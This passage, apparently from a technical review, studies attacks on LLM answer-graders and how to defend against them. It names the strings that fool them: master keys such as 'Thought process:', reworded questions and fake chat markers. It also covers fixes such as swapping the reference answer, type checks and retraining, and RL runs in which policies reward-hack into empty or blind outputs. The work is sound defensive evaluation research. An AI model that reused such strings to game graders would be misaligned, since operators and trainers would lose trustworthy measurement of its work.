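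The prompt could also cause some of the false alarms. "The 2002 Winter Olympics were held in Salt Lake City" repeats most of the words in the question, so an evaluator could pass it for aligning with the question. GPT-4o wrote the correct answers for HotpotQA, SQuAD and TriviaQA by putting the reference into a full sentence. When GPT-4o was the evaluator, 14 of its 19 false alarms came from HotpotQA and SQuAD, but none came from TriviaQA, so this can't be the whole explanation.

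A better experiment would cross the two prompts with the two references:

| Prompt | True reference | Fake reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Liu and colleagues ran this | Missing |
| Counterfactual | Missing | Liu and colleagues ran this |

The important cell is the top right one, which uses the standard prompt word for word and changes only the reference. If reworded questions still pass there and correct answers fail, swapping the reference is enough to detect the attack. If reworded questions mostly fail there, their original passes depended on the reference, and the added instruction produced the reported detection rates. The first outcome seems more likely for this standard prompt, because a reworded question doesn't contradict "Penguin" any more than it contradicts "Salt Lake City".

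The experiment also needs a repeat of the top left cell. At a temperature of 0.7, some verdicts will differ between two identical runs, and without the repeat nobody can tell this noise from an effect of the reference. For the 1,800 submissions in the original test, the two missing cells and the repeat would take 5,400 calls per evaluator.

An operator using the method now should probably keep their own grading prompt for both calls. Otherwise, if their prompt is strict and rejects incomplete answers, the second call would replace it with one that accepts reworded questions, and the two verdicts would measure different things.

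### Swaps that keep the prompt fixed

A later swapped-reference experiment by Lee and colleagues supplies part of the missing control. They kept the prompt fixed and graded correct answers against false references, which is what happens to an honest contestant in counterfactual evaluation. The share of these answers that passes is an upper limit on the false alarm rate, because the rule flags only answers that also pass the first grading.

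The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the four datasets for random substitutes of the same type and for plausible ones. Each rate is again 100 minus the accuracy in the paper.

| Evaluator | Correct answers that pass against a random substitute | Correct answers that pass against a plausible substitute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.7–8.2% | 0.7–3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5–14.5% | 0.5–6.3% |
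| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2–3.8% | 1.7–33.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 2.5–16.1% | 4.0–36.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8–52.0% | 30.6–70.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 8.2–76.9% | 7.7–59.2% |

GPT-4o's false alarm rate of 3.2% in the blind-attack experiment falls inside both of its ranges, but the ranges are wide. In the example with 10,000 submissions, about 70% of flags are real attacks if the rate is 0.5%, and only about 11% are if it is 14.5%. The rate therefore depends at least as much on the questions and the fakes as on the evaluator, so operators have to measure it on their own data.

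Qwen-2.5-72B's two highest rates are on the science questions. On PopQA, which mostly asks who somebody is or who did something, its rate is about 8%.

These results cover only half of the control, because the experiment contains no blind submissions. Adding the reworded questions and master keys from earlier experiments would take little effort and would show for the first time how well a bare swap separates honest answers from blind ones.

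In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner controlled swap on a related task. They studied judges that check the values an AI agent passes to a software tool, such as the ID of a rental car. One test changed only the value named in the reference, and the verdicts followed the change on two of their benchmarks.

Another test changed only the position of the correct entry in a list of eight. In one version, the judge could see the correct entry. In the other, that entry came after the point where the input was cut off, while a wrong value stayed visible. AUROC is the chance that a judge scores a correct value above an incorrect one, where 50% is guessing. With the correct entry cut off, it fell from between 92% and 100% to between 40% and 49% for all four judges. The judges tended to favor whichever value they could see.

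An operator who swaps the reference answer also has to change or remove every other passage in the grading prompt that contains the true answer, including worked solutions and lists of accepted aliases. The evaluator in *Wrong and More Confident*, for example, receives a worked solution as well as a short reference answer. If the operator replaces "Salt Lake City" with "Penguin" but leaves a solution that names the true city, the evaluator may still pass a correct answer because the solution supports it.

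Tool-call judges tend to follow a supplied value, but answer checkers may not. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reviews studies in which models followed false scores, false assurances about code and corrupted tool outputs. It treats wrong reference answers as an exception, citing Lee and colleagues, and concludes that how far a model follows a signal depends on the task and the form of the signal. Answer checkers may differ because they often have prior knowledge of the answer, such as where the Olympics took place, whereas a tool-call judge usually has no prior knowledge of a car's ID.

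### Choosing the fake references

A fake reference can fail because it is so absurd that the evaluator ignores it, or so close to the truth that the evaluator accepts the true answer as a match. The swapped-reference results suggest that strong and weak evaluators need different kinds of fakes. With plausible substitutes, GPT-4o and GPT-5 produced fewer false passes on most datasets, while Llama-3.1-8B produced more on all four.

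The likely reason is that Llama-3.1-8B has trouble telling similar answers apart. It made the same kind of mistake without any swap, passing 53.5% of plausible wrong answers when Lee and colleagues gave it the original science references.

For names and places, a different answer of the same type is a reasonable default for the fake reference. A same-type fake also catches some attacks, such as listing every possible AIME answer, that the decision rule would accept as correct if the fake were absurd.

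**Yes-or-no questions** have only one fake reference of the same type, the opposite answer. Any additional fakes have to be unrelated, such as "Penguin", which makes little sense as an answer to "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" An evaluator given such a reference may grade from its own knowledge instead. Gemma-3-12B flagged 15 of 100 correct answers on StrategyQA, the yes-or-no dataset, but only 13 of 500 on the other five datasets. GPT-4o flagged one on StrategyQA, so this isn't a problem for every evaluator.

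For yes-or-no questions, the opposite answer is probably the best fake reference, provided the evaluator will accept a reference it disagrees with. If it won't, the operator can require contestants to submit only "yes" or "no" and check for an exact match with the correct answer. A submission that just rewords the question then fails automatically, without a second grading.

For numerical questions, the fake reference has to lie outside the grading rule's tolerance. Under the SimpleQA prompt, "124k" counts as correct when the reference is "120k", so 124k would be a useless fake for 120k. Lee and colleagues asked GPT-5 for a "nearby number" when generating plausible substitutes, which makes a fake within the tolerance more likely. One of their random swaps changed the reference for the number of University of California campuses from 10 to 126, which is safely different.

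The operator also has to check that the fake answer isn't equivalent to the original. For example, "90 minutes" can't serve as a fake for "1.5 hours", or 0.5 as a fake for 1/2. If the reference includes an acceptable range, as in SimpleQA Verified, the fake needs its own range that doesn't overlap with the original. A short script can make most of these checks after converting units.

A distant number has its own drawback on easy arithmetic, because an evaluator that solves the problem itself may use its own answer instead. Reported false alarms on GSM8K were rare for the evaluators that could grade it well, with none in 100 for GPT-4o and o1 and five in 100 for GPT-4o-mini.

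**Testing each fake before use.** An operator can submit the true reference answer as a contestant's answer and grade it against the fake, which it should fail. If it passes, either the fake overlaps with the true answer or the evaluator passes correct answers despite the fake. In both cases, the swap would falsely flag honest contestants on that question. The operator can then try another fake, and exclude the question from automatic flagging if several fail. The test takes one call per fake and doesn't need repeating for each contestant. No published experiment appears to have measured how many false alarms it would prevent, and a longer or differently worded correct answer could still pass where the bare reference failed.

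Lee and colleagues screened their plausible substitutes in a related way. They asked all thirteen evaluators whether each substitute was the correct answer, and kept only those that no evaluator accepted. This removes substitutes that might be true, but an evaluator can still overrule the ones that remain.

### Honest answers that pass twice, and errors that pass only once

Ambiguous questions can cause false alarms even with a good fake reference. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a paper on when models should ask for clarification, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade answers against references and checked 30 of the verdicts by hand. The only error was on the question "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" The reference answered one interpretation, about who plays the girl in the 2003 film. Gemini passed a submission that explicitly said it was answering a more obvious one, about the characters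 in the story.

That submission didn't match the true reference, and it probably wouldn't match a fake one either. If the evaluator passed it both times for the same reason, the rule would classify it as an attack, even though the contestant had made a sensible attempt at a badly worded question. One error in 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 17%, which is too wide a range to be a useful estimate of how often this happens. The error is still another reason to have a person read flagged submissions. Repeated flags on different contestants' answers to the same question suggest that the question or its reference needs repair.

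The rule also doesn't catch ordinary grading errors. If an evaluator mistakes a wrong answer for a match with the true reference, the answer passes the first grading and then fails against an unrelated fake reference, as a correct answer would. With o1, five of the 600 ordinary wrong answers passed standard evaluation, and all five remained accepted after the second grading. Counterfactual evaluation also doesn't cover submissions whose effect depends on the reference shown in the prompt.

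Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the framework's decisions with human judgments, which they had not yet done. They labeled each submission according to how they had generated it. GPT-4o, which was also one of the evaluators, wrote all the submissions in a fairly uniform style. Real contestants write partial answers, long explanations, hedged guesses and answers followed by a restatement of the question. Before letting the rule affect anyone's score, an operator should therefore run it on a sample of real submissions and read the flagged ones and some of the accepted ones.

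## Changing the evaluator so that blind submissions fail

Swapping the reference answer catches blind submissions that the evaluator has already passed once. An operator can also change the evaluator so that these submissions fail the first time they are graded. The changes below are ordered roughly from fewest to most resources required, and several also make some correct answers fail.

### Checking for an answer before calling the model

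The simplest fix is to run a short program before the evaluator that fails any submission without an answer of the right type. For the AIME, a program that accepts only whole numbers from 0 to 999 rejects every master key without a model call. A contestant can still submit "7" every time, but whether that guess passes depends on the reference answer.

The program should send the evaluator only the answer it extracts. A reworded arithmetic problem contains numbers, so it would get past a program that only checks whether the text contains one. If the program instead sends only the last number, the evaluator receives an ordinary wrong answer. The program also has to check the type of what it extracts. The grading prompt in *From Accuracy to Robustness* has a field for an extracted answer, but nothing prevented that answer from being a single opening brace, which one evaluator often marked correct.

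Free text is harder to check this way. A program can reject blank submissions and bare punctuation, but a rule against repeating the question would also reject correct answers that reuse its wording, such as "The 2002 Winter Olympics were held in Salt Lake City." A list of banned phrases is easy to get around. If the list contains "Let's solve this problem step by step.", a contestant can write "Let's do this step by step." instead. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o passed that version on 50.0% of GSM8K questions.

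### Replacing the model with rules

When answers are mathematical, a rule-based checker can often decide on its own whether a submission is correct. Math-Verify, a program from Hugging Face, parses two expressions and tests whether they are equivalent. Nothing a contestant writes can change how it compares them.

The price is correct answers that the rules don't recognise. *From Accuracy to Robustness* measured three such checkers on answers from a strong open reasoning model. Their precision was at least 98% on every dataset, but their recall varied widely:

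| Dataset | VERL | Qwen-Math | Math-Verify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| ORZ-Math (mathematics) | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| Skywork-OR1 (harder mathematics) | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 35% | 58% | 47% |

GPT-4o's labels for this test agreed closely with human judgments on a sample of 1,000 (kappa 0.93). The VERL checker mostly compares strings, while the other two interpret mathematical notation. Even so, one rejected answer was n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, which equals the reference answer, the number of ways to choose four things from n.

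Recall was also lower for stronger models, averaging 92% for two that reason at length. This is probably because they solve harder problems, whose answers can take more forms. In a competition, the best contestants would therefore lose the most marks.

*VerifyBench* (2025) is a benchmark for checkers that compare an answer with a reference. It covers numbers, expressions, multiple-choice letters and strings. Zhao and colleagues found that Math-Verify was 66.95% accurate on it, compared with 94.15% for GPT-4o. On the benchmark's harder version the gap was smaller, at 76.00% against 84.30%. Math-Verify is a mathematics parser and isn't designed for verbal answers, so these figures probably understate its accuracy on mathematics alone.

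The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that Math-Verify can err on non-standard formatting and on problems with several answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares Math-Verify with 13 model-based evaluators on 168 cases, and trains models with rewards from each kind of checker. It concludes that a strong model-based evaluator matters most when answers are hard to verify.

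Many operators combine rules with a language model that grades only what the rules reject. With Qwen2.5-7B as the model, this raised recall on the four mathematical datasets from 88–95% to 90–98%, with precision of at least 97%. But the combination sends nearly every blind submission to the model. Putting the type check between the two stages fixes this. The rules pass any match, the type check fails anything that isn't an answer, and the model grades the rest.

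### Leaving the question out of the prompt

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large evaluators sometimes solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the submission. If the two agree, the evaluator outputs YES, whatever the submission contains. The researchers sometimes saw this in Claude 4 Sonnet but rarely in other models.

An evaluator can't solve a question that isn't in its prompt, so the question was removed and the submission and the reference were kept. The table shows the mean pass rate of the ten master keys.

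| Dataset | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Without | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |

This is a very large improvement for an edit that shortens the prompt, but the 7B model still passed "Solution" on 22.2% of MATH problems.

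The 50.1% on NaturalReasoning is harder to explain, because the model had no question to solve. Reference answers there are often long, so perhaps the model assesses whether the reference itself is a sound explanation, but no experiment has tested this.

Some answers can't be compared without the question:

- If the reference is π/4 and the submission is 45°, they match when the question asks for an angle. As a plain number, π/4 is about 0.785.
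- If the reference is "5%" and the submission is "5", they match when the question asks for a percentage.
- If the reference is "B" and the submission is "Salt Lake City", the evaluator needs the list of options.

An operator can avoid some of these problems by writing units and accepted alternatives into the reference. Zhao and colleagues recommend dropping the question only for mathematics, and they didn't measure how many correct answers the shorter prompt rejects. *From Accuracy to Robustness* gives a rough idea, because its untrained evaluators graded without the question. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, passed 88% to 95% of correct answers on the four mathematical datasets. The paper has no matching run with the question, so we can't tell how many of the rejections were caused by removing it.

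A submission that rewords the question could also defeat this repair, because it puts the question back into the prompt. Nobody appears to have tested the repair against such submissions. An operator who removes the question should include them in the next audit.

### Reasoning first and taking a vote

An evaluator that has to explain its comparison before giving a verdict might be more likely to reject a submission that contains only a colon. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. They sampled five outputs for each submission at a temperature of 0.2 and used the majority verdict. The means below cover all ten master keys and five datasets.

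| Evaluator | Immediate verdict | Reasoning and a vote of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 69.4% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9% | 41.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 40.4% |

Three of the four improved, but none became safe. The exception is Qwen2.5-7B, which had by far the lowest rate to begin with.

The results by dataset suggest that evaluators solve the questions themselves, and that step-by-step reasoning lets them finish an easy problem and find that their result equals the reference. On GSM8K's easy arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%, and the two largest models ended above 95%. On the much harder AIME problems, Qwen2.5-7B's rate barely changed (3.9% to 4.2%) and the other three models' rates fell. This explanation is only a guess, but it fits the effect of removing the question.

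Voting can't rescue an evaluator that is usually wrong. If each of five independent outputs passes a submission with probability p, the chance that at least three pass is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.2 this is about 6%, but for p = 0.8 it is about 94%. Voting therefore lowers the error rate when p is below 0.5 and raises it when p is above 0.5. At a low temperature the five outputs also tend to agree, so voting changes the error rate less than the formula implies.

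The experiment changed the prompt and added the vote at the same time, so it doesn't show what either does alone. With both changes, if each explanation runs to 200 tokens, the evaluator writes about 1,000 tokens per submission instead of one word. An operator using an evaluator like Qwen2.5-7B would get a worse result despite the extra computation.

### Choosing a different model

Using a larger model doesn't reliably help either. Zhao and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5 with the same prompt, and the blind pass rate rose, fell and rose again as size increased. The paper plots the rates for the middle sizes but doesn't give the numbers, so the table describes those rates in words.

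| Parameters | Mean pass rate of master keys | Agreement with people (kappa) | VerifyBench accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | Lowest | 0.10 | 55.15% |
| 1.5 billion | Much higher | 0.83 | 83.95% |
| 3 billion | Much higher | 0.82 | 88.35% |
| 7 billion | 12.6% | 0.80 | 89.05% |
| 14 billion | Low | 0.88 | 92.40% |
| 32 billion | Higher again | 0.88 | 93.25% |
| 72 billion | 66.8% | 0.88 | 94.30% |

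The smallest model has the lowest blind pass rate, but its verdicts are close to random. From 14 to 72 billion parameters, the blind pass rate rises sharply, while VerifyBench accuracy rises by only about two points and agreement with people stays the same. Zhao and colleagues tentatively attribute the largest models' results to the models solving the problems themselves, and they favor medium-sized models.

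That advice may hold only for their prompt. In the attack tests of *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Qwen2.5-72B was one of the most resistant evaluators, with a mean pass rate of 1.2%. If those tests used the same prompt as the accuracy tests, which leaves out the question, the two results are consistent, because a large model can't solve a question it can't see. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, the version specialised for mathematics, averaged 12.0%, so skill at the subject may be a disadvantage.

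A model trained to check answers can be better or worse than a general one at rejecting blind submissions. xVerify, which outputs a verdict without explaining it, passed almost none of them, while its 3-billion-parameter version passed between 92% and 99% of correct answers on the mathematical datasets. Training on about 20,000 labeled comparisons made R1-Distill-Verifier more accurate, but the share of misleading prefixes it passed rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. The trained version's prompt also included the question, at least in the accuracy tests, so training may not be the only cause.

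*From Accuracy to Robustness* attributes xVerify's resistance partly to its not writing out any reasoning that a submission could steer. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-72B also gave an immediate verdict in the master-key experiment and still accepted two thirds of the submissions. xVerify's training probably matters more than its output format.

### Removing suspicious text from submissions

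If a submission imitates the hidden markers that chat software uses to identify each speaker, the evaluator may treat part of it as something other than the contestant's answer. Removing these markers takes little effort and rarely affects a sincere answer.

Li and colleagues estimated how much of the problem such text causes. They took a pool of strings that had worked on at least one evaluator and removed every string containing a chat marker, a speaker's role, a label such as "answer" or "solution", or a verdict word such as "yes". A question counts toward the pass rates if any remaining string got a pass on it.

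| Evaluator | All strings | After removing suspicious strings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omni-Judge | 30.4% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.3% | 94.5% |

The two evaluators have different weaknesses. Nearly every blind submission that Omni-Judge accepted imitated formatting or contained one of the listed words. Qwen3-30B also accepted ordinary text, such as the word "Okay" followed by a comma.

These figures describe a change to the test that an operator couldn't use as a filter, because it would also reject the many correct solutions that contain words like "answer". Li and colleagues also tried a realistic filter, which stripped the chat markers from each string and tidied its spacing before grading. On Qwen3-30B, the pass rate went from 96% to 97%, a difference they attribute to chance. They don't report testing the filter on Omni-Judge, where it would be more likely to help.

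On questions with numerical answers, the type check described earlier would stop "Okay," before it reached Qwen3-30B. When answers are in words, no filter could remove every harmless-looking phrase without damaging sincere submissions, so the evaluator itself has to change.

### Retraining on responses that contain no answer

Zhao and colleagues retrained evaluators to reject responses that only begin a solution. They started with 160,000 graded responses collected by another team. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution, kept only its first sentence, and labeled that sentence NO. One typical sentence lists the quantities to find (the mode, median and average of some students' donations) but calculates none of them.

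They trained two Qwen2.5 models on all 180,000 examples and called them Master-RMs (master reward models). None of the ten master keys appeared in the added examples. The table compares the Master-RMs with Multi-sub RM, which the other team had trained on the original 160,000 examples, starting from the same 7B model.

| Evaluator | Mean pass rate | Worst pass rate | Agreement with people (kappa) | VerifyBench accuracy |
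| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-sub RM (7B) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 95.00% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 94.45% |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 | 95.15% |

The added examples lowered both pass rates and hardly worsened ordinary grading, since a difference of 0.01 in kappa on 500 responses is negligible. The 32B model costs more to run and was slightly less resistant to blind submissions.

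But Multi-sub RM was already at 1.1% without the added examples, while the untrained 7B model was at 12.6%. The prompts differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but ordinary training on graded answers seems to account for most of the reduction. This is surprising, because Qwen2.5-72B labeled the original 160,000 examples, and it passes two thirds of master keys. The responses it graded were mostly real attempts, so perhaps the trained model saw too few blind submissions to learn the same fault.

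Li and colleagues later tested both 7B models on a much larger pool of strings:

| Dataset | Multi-sub RM | Master-RM-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME | 2.25% | 2.25% |
| MATH | 10.77% | 9.63% |
| GSM8K | 9.18% | 8.86% |
| Multi-subject | 2.48% | 2.33% |

These rates count a question if any string passed, so they aren't comparable with the means above. The useful comparison is between the columns, which differ very little. The 20,000 first sentences made the evaluator better at rejecting master keys but gave little extra protection against other strings. These two are also the only specialised evaluators that passed no wrong solution with a string attached.

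### Retraining on strings that worked

Li and colleagues used their pool of successful strings to build 10,000 training examples for each evaluator, half labeled YES and half NO. The YES examples contained the reference answer in various untidy forms. The NO examples were a mix of the strings alone, the strings inside plausible solutions, and ordinary wrong answers. The team trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that takes much less compute to train than the whole model.

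They trained each evaluator on strings found with models from its own family, such as Llama, and tested it on strings from other families as well. They also compared two ways of choosing the strings: sampling them as they occurred in the pool, and sorting them into nine classes by form and giving each class equal weight. A question again counts toward the rates if any string passed.

| Evaluator | Training | Strings from its own family | Strings from other families |
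| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B | None | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| | As they occurred | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| | Equal classes | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Omni-Judge | None | 99.1% | 30.4% |
| | As they occurred | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| | Equal classes | 0.2% | 10.0% |

On Qwen3-30B, either method almost eliminated the problem. On Omni-Judge, training on the strings as they occurred stopped the strings it had seen from passing but had no effect on the others. Of the 265 strings in its training pool, 230 belonged to two classes. Most of the strings that still worked imitated a heading for the reference answer, a type the pool hardly included.

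Smaller training sets for Omni-Judge produced erratic results:

| Strings in the training set | Pass rate, other families | Correct answers passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5, one from each of five classes | 1.25% | 83.5% |
| 10, covering all nine classes | 3.99% | 100% |
| 20, spread over the classes | 12.50% | 100% |
| 50, mostly from two classes | 99.92% | 100% |
| 10 that had worked most often | 98.17% | 100% |
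| The ten master keys | 15.00% | 100% |

After retraining with five strings, the evaluator rejected nearly every attack but also rejected about one correct answer in six, so a contestant who could answer 40% of the questions would score only about 33%. Retraining with 50 strings tripled the pass rate on strings from other families, although the rate on strings from the family used in training was 0.67%. An operator who tested only the kinds of string used in training would have concluded that the retraining worked.

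Each of these results comes from a single training run, so the differences between 4%, 10% and 15% may be partly due to chance. The same experiment on Multi-sub RM gave rates between 0.5% and 1.0% regardless of the number of strings. That supports Li and colleagues' view that the lopsided Llama pool caused the problem.

The near-zero rates also didn't hold when Li and colleagues repeated their search with a different random seed and found 3,954 new strings. The retrained Qwen3-30B passed at least one of them on 10.25% of questions, up from 0.4% in the earlier test. The rate for Omni-Judge was 12.25% after training with equal classes and 31.0% after training on strings as they occurred. Searches that used the retrained evaluators found no strings that worked. An attacker may therefore succeed by searching with other models, even if a search with the repaired evaluator finds nothing.

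### What the retraining tests leave out

The 100% in the last column above is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the correct answers in that test had the same untidy format as the training examples. An evaluator could pass all of them and still reject a correct answer written in a contestant's own words. Zhao and colleagues used a better test, comparing verdicts with human judgments on responses that a model had written normally.

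A retrained evaluator might also have learned to reject certain strings wherever they appear. To test for this, Li and colleagues gave the retrained Omni-Judge wrong answers without any attack string, and it accepted only 9 of 11,400 on MATH. But Omni-Judge already rejected nearly all such answers before retraining, so the result would be the same if it had learned to reject the strings. A more informative test would attach the strings to correct answers. If the evaluator rejects those answers, it is reacting to the strings instead of comparing answers.

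Retraining also requires control of the model's weights. Someone who uses a commercial model through an API usually has to rely on the prompt, the type check and the choice of model, or switch to an open evaluator.

### Which repair suits which kind of answer

The table gives a reasonable starting point for each kind of answer. After any change, the operator should repeat the full audit with both controls, because a fix that helps one evaluator can harm another. If a language model still makes the decision, swapping the reference is still a useful second defence.

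| Kind of answer | Repair to try first | What to re-measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice letter | Extract the letter and compare it by rule | Correct responses from which the rule extracts no letter |
| Plain number | Check the type, then compare by rule | Correct answers with units, commas or unusual formatting |
| Mathematical expression | Rules first, then a type check, then a model that doesn't see the question | Recall for strong and weak contestants separately; reworded questions |
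| Answer whose meaning depends on the question | Keep the question; write units and accepted forms into the reference | Correct answers that omit units or use another form; master keys |
| Name or short phrase | A strict prompt and a model that did well in an audit on similar questions | Reworded questions, master keys and close variants of both |
| Long explanation | An evaluator retrained on varied blind submissions | Agreement with people on real responses; strings of kinds absent from training; correct answers with a string attached |

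## Blind submissions when the evaluator supplies the training reward

When an evaluator supplies the training reward, its false passes can make the policy produce more and more blind submissions. In the worst recorded runs, almost all of the policy's submissions were blind by the end.

### How training finds a blind submission

Most of the runs below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a training algorithm that compares several outputs for the same question. Training can go wrong like this:

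1. The policy writes several outputs for each question, with some randomness. Most are attempts at an answer, but occasionally one is blank or stops after "Thought process:".
2. The evaluator wrongly passes the output that stopped early.
3. The algorithm calculates an advantage for each output, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
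5. In later rounds the policy produces more outputs of this kind, and the evaluator passes many of them too.
6. Eventually nearly every output is blind, and correct answers are too rare for training to reinforce them.

Suppose the policy can solve 10% of the hard questions in its training set and 90% of the easy ones, while the evaluator passes "Thought process:" on 60% of both. An honest attempt then earns an average reward of 0.1 on a hard question and 0.9 on an easy one, while submitting "Thought process:" earns 0.6 on either. If half the questions are hard, honest attempts average 0.5, so a policy that always submits "Thought process:" gets more reward than one that always tries to answer.

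GRPO strengthens the effect on hard questions. Suppose the policy writes eight outputs for a question, seven of them honest attempts and one a blind output that passes:

| Question | Honest attempts that pass | Advantage of the blind output | Advantage of each failed attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | 0 of 7 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| Easy | 6 of 7 | +0.35 | −2.47 |

On the hard question, the blind output is the only one that passes, so its advantage is seven times as large as on the easy question.

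Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern in real training. They first fine-tuned a policy with 1.5 billion parameters so that it sometimes produced blind strings, then trained it on either hard questions (about 17% solved at the start) or easy ones (about 76%). Across twelve matched pairs of runs, the policy came to exploit the evaluator in seven of the runs on hard questions and in none of the runs on easy ones.

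A false pass does lasting damage only if the policy can learn to cause it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added known kinds of error to an exact arithmetic checker. Moderate rates of random error slowed training but barely changed the final accuracy. When the checker passed every output that contained the word "python", accuracy fell to nearly zero, even though few outputs triggered the error at first. The policy had started to write Python code, which it couldn't run, and make up the result.

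When the trigger was "Certainly", the policy mostly opened with that word and then solved the problem, so accuracy stalled below its normal level but didn't collapse. *Checking the Checkers* reports final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python". A blind submission is more like the "python" case, because it replaces an answer. The paper also reports that policies did not exploit an error that occurred only half the time.

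### The run that led to the master keys

Zhao and colleagues discovered master keys because one of their training runs failed. They were using REINFORCE to train Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the evaluator. During the run, the 7B model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

The trained policy answered 94.26% of 5,000 other questions with "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The evaluator passed about 90% of these responses, so the model would have looked excellent to anyone who checked only the reward.

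The policy's KL divergence from its starting model surged at the same time. KL divergence compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. For example, if the starting model gave "Thought Process:" as its whole answer once in a million tries and the trained policy did so 94% of the time, the divergence would be about 13.

Training included a penalty for divergence, with a weight of 0.01. Ignoring reward normalisation, the penalty in this example would be about 0.13, which is small compared with the reward of 1 for each pass. A penalty this small can't be relied on to prevent a collapse.

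This run is good evidence that such collapses can happen without planted strings and with a large evaluator that grades ordinary answers well, but a single run doesn't show how often they happen.

Machine translation researchers encountered a related problem earlier. BLEURT is a neural metric that scores a translation by comparing it with a reference translation. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) studied such metrics through minimum risk training, which trains a translation system to score well on a chosen metric. The paper's "universal translations" are the counterpart of master keys.

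### Ten runs with each evaluator

To compare evaluators, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small policy, with GRPO on 500 questions from MATH. They used ten random seeds with the original Qwen3-30B as the evaluator and ten with the version they had retrained on successful attack strings, then did the same with GSM8K. Each run lasted 500 steps and produced 8,000 outputs.

| | MATH, original | MATH, retrained | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, retrained |
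| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that collapsed | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| False passes per run, mean | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| False passes per run, median | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Precision of the evaluator | 52.5% | 87.9% | 78.6% | 96.7% |
| True accuracy of the policy | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

A run counted as collapsed if it had at least 200 false passes, a low threshold equal to 2.5% of its outputs. Two of the three collapsed GSM8K runs had 236 and 275 false passes, and about 80% of their passes were correct. The third had 5,629 false passes and ended with empty outputs. That run produced 43% of all false passes in the 20 runs with the original evaluator, so the medians describe a typical run better than the means.

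If both evaluators were equally prone to collapse, the chance that all five collapsed MATH runs would have used the original evaluator is only about 1.6%. For the three collapsed GSM8K runs it is about 10.5%, which is weak evidence by itself. The counts of false passes are more convincing. If we pair each run that used the original evaluator with each run that used the retrained one, the original gave more false passes in about 94 of the 100 pairs on GSM8K and in 97 on MATH.

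The true accuracies are less certain. An output counted as correct if it contained the reference answer as text or matched it numerically. Li and colleagues treat these figures as showing only the direction of the difference.

Empty outputs made up 88% of the original evaluator's false passes (11,594 of 13,190). The retrained evaluator passed only 74 empty outputs in its 20 runs. The policy also found, on its own, some of the formatting tricks used in the fixed-string tests. On MATH, for example, 33 outputs repeated the label "Assistant".

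Li and colleagues describe one MATH run that collapsed. The policy wrote coherent solutions until step 149, then produced strings of repeated programming terms, and by step 170 its outputs were empty. On one question with the reference answer 120, the evaluator passed one of these strings after making up the statement that the number was 120.

However, false passes may not fully explain this run. At 16 outputs per step, the policy produced 5,280 outputs after step 170, but the evaluator passed only about 200 empty or nearly empty outputs in the entire run. If the later outputs were almost all empty, the evaluator rejected more than 95% of them. The policy may have been stuck, because when every output in a group fails, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

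Outputs also shrank below 30 words in two of the ten MATH runs with the retrained evaluator, although neither run reached 200 false passes. So something else in the training set-up must also shorten outputs. An evaluator that passes empty text makes this instability worse and harder to notice.

### What a static audit can miss

Li and colleagues also trained the same small policy with two specialised evaluators, and the results were nearly the opposite of what their static tests, the ones with fixed strings, would suggest:

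| Evaluator | MATH questions on which at least one string passed | Result of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B, original | 100% | 5 of 10 runs collapsed |
| Omni-Judge | 99.4% | No collapse |
| General-Verifier | 0.0% | 5 of 5 runs collapsed |

Omni-Judge is most vulnerable to text that imitates chat formatting, which the small policy never produced. The policy produced empty and wrong outputs, but Omni-Judge rejected them.

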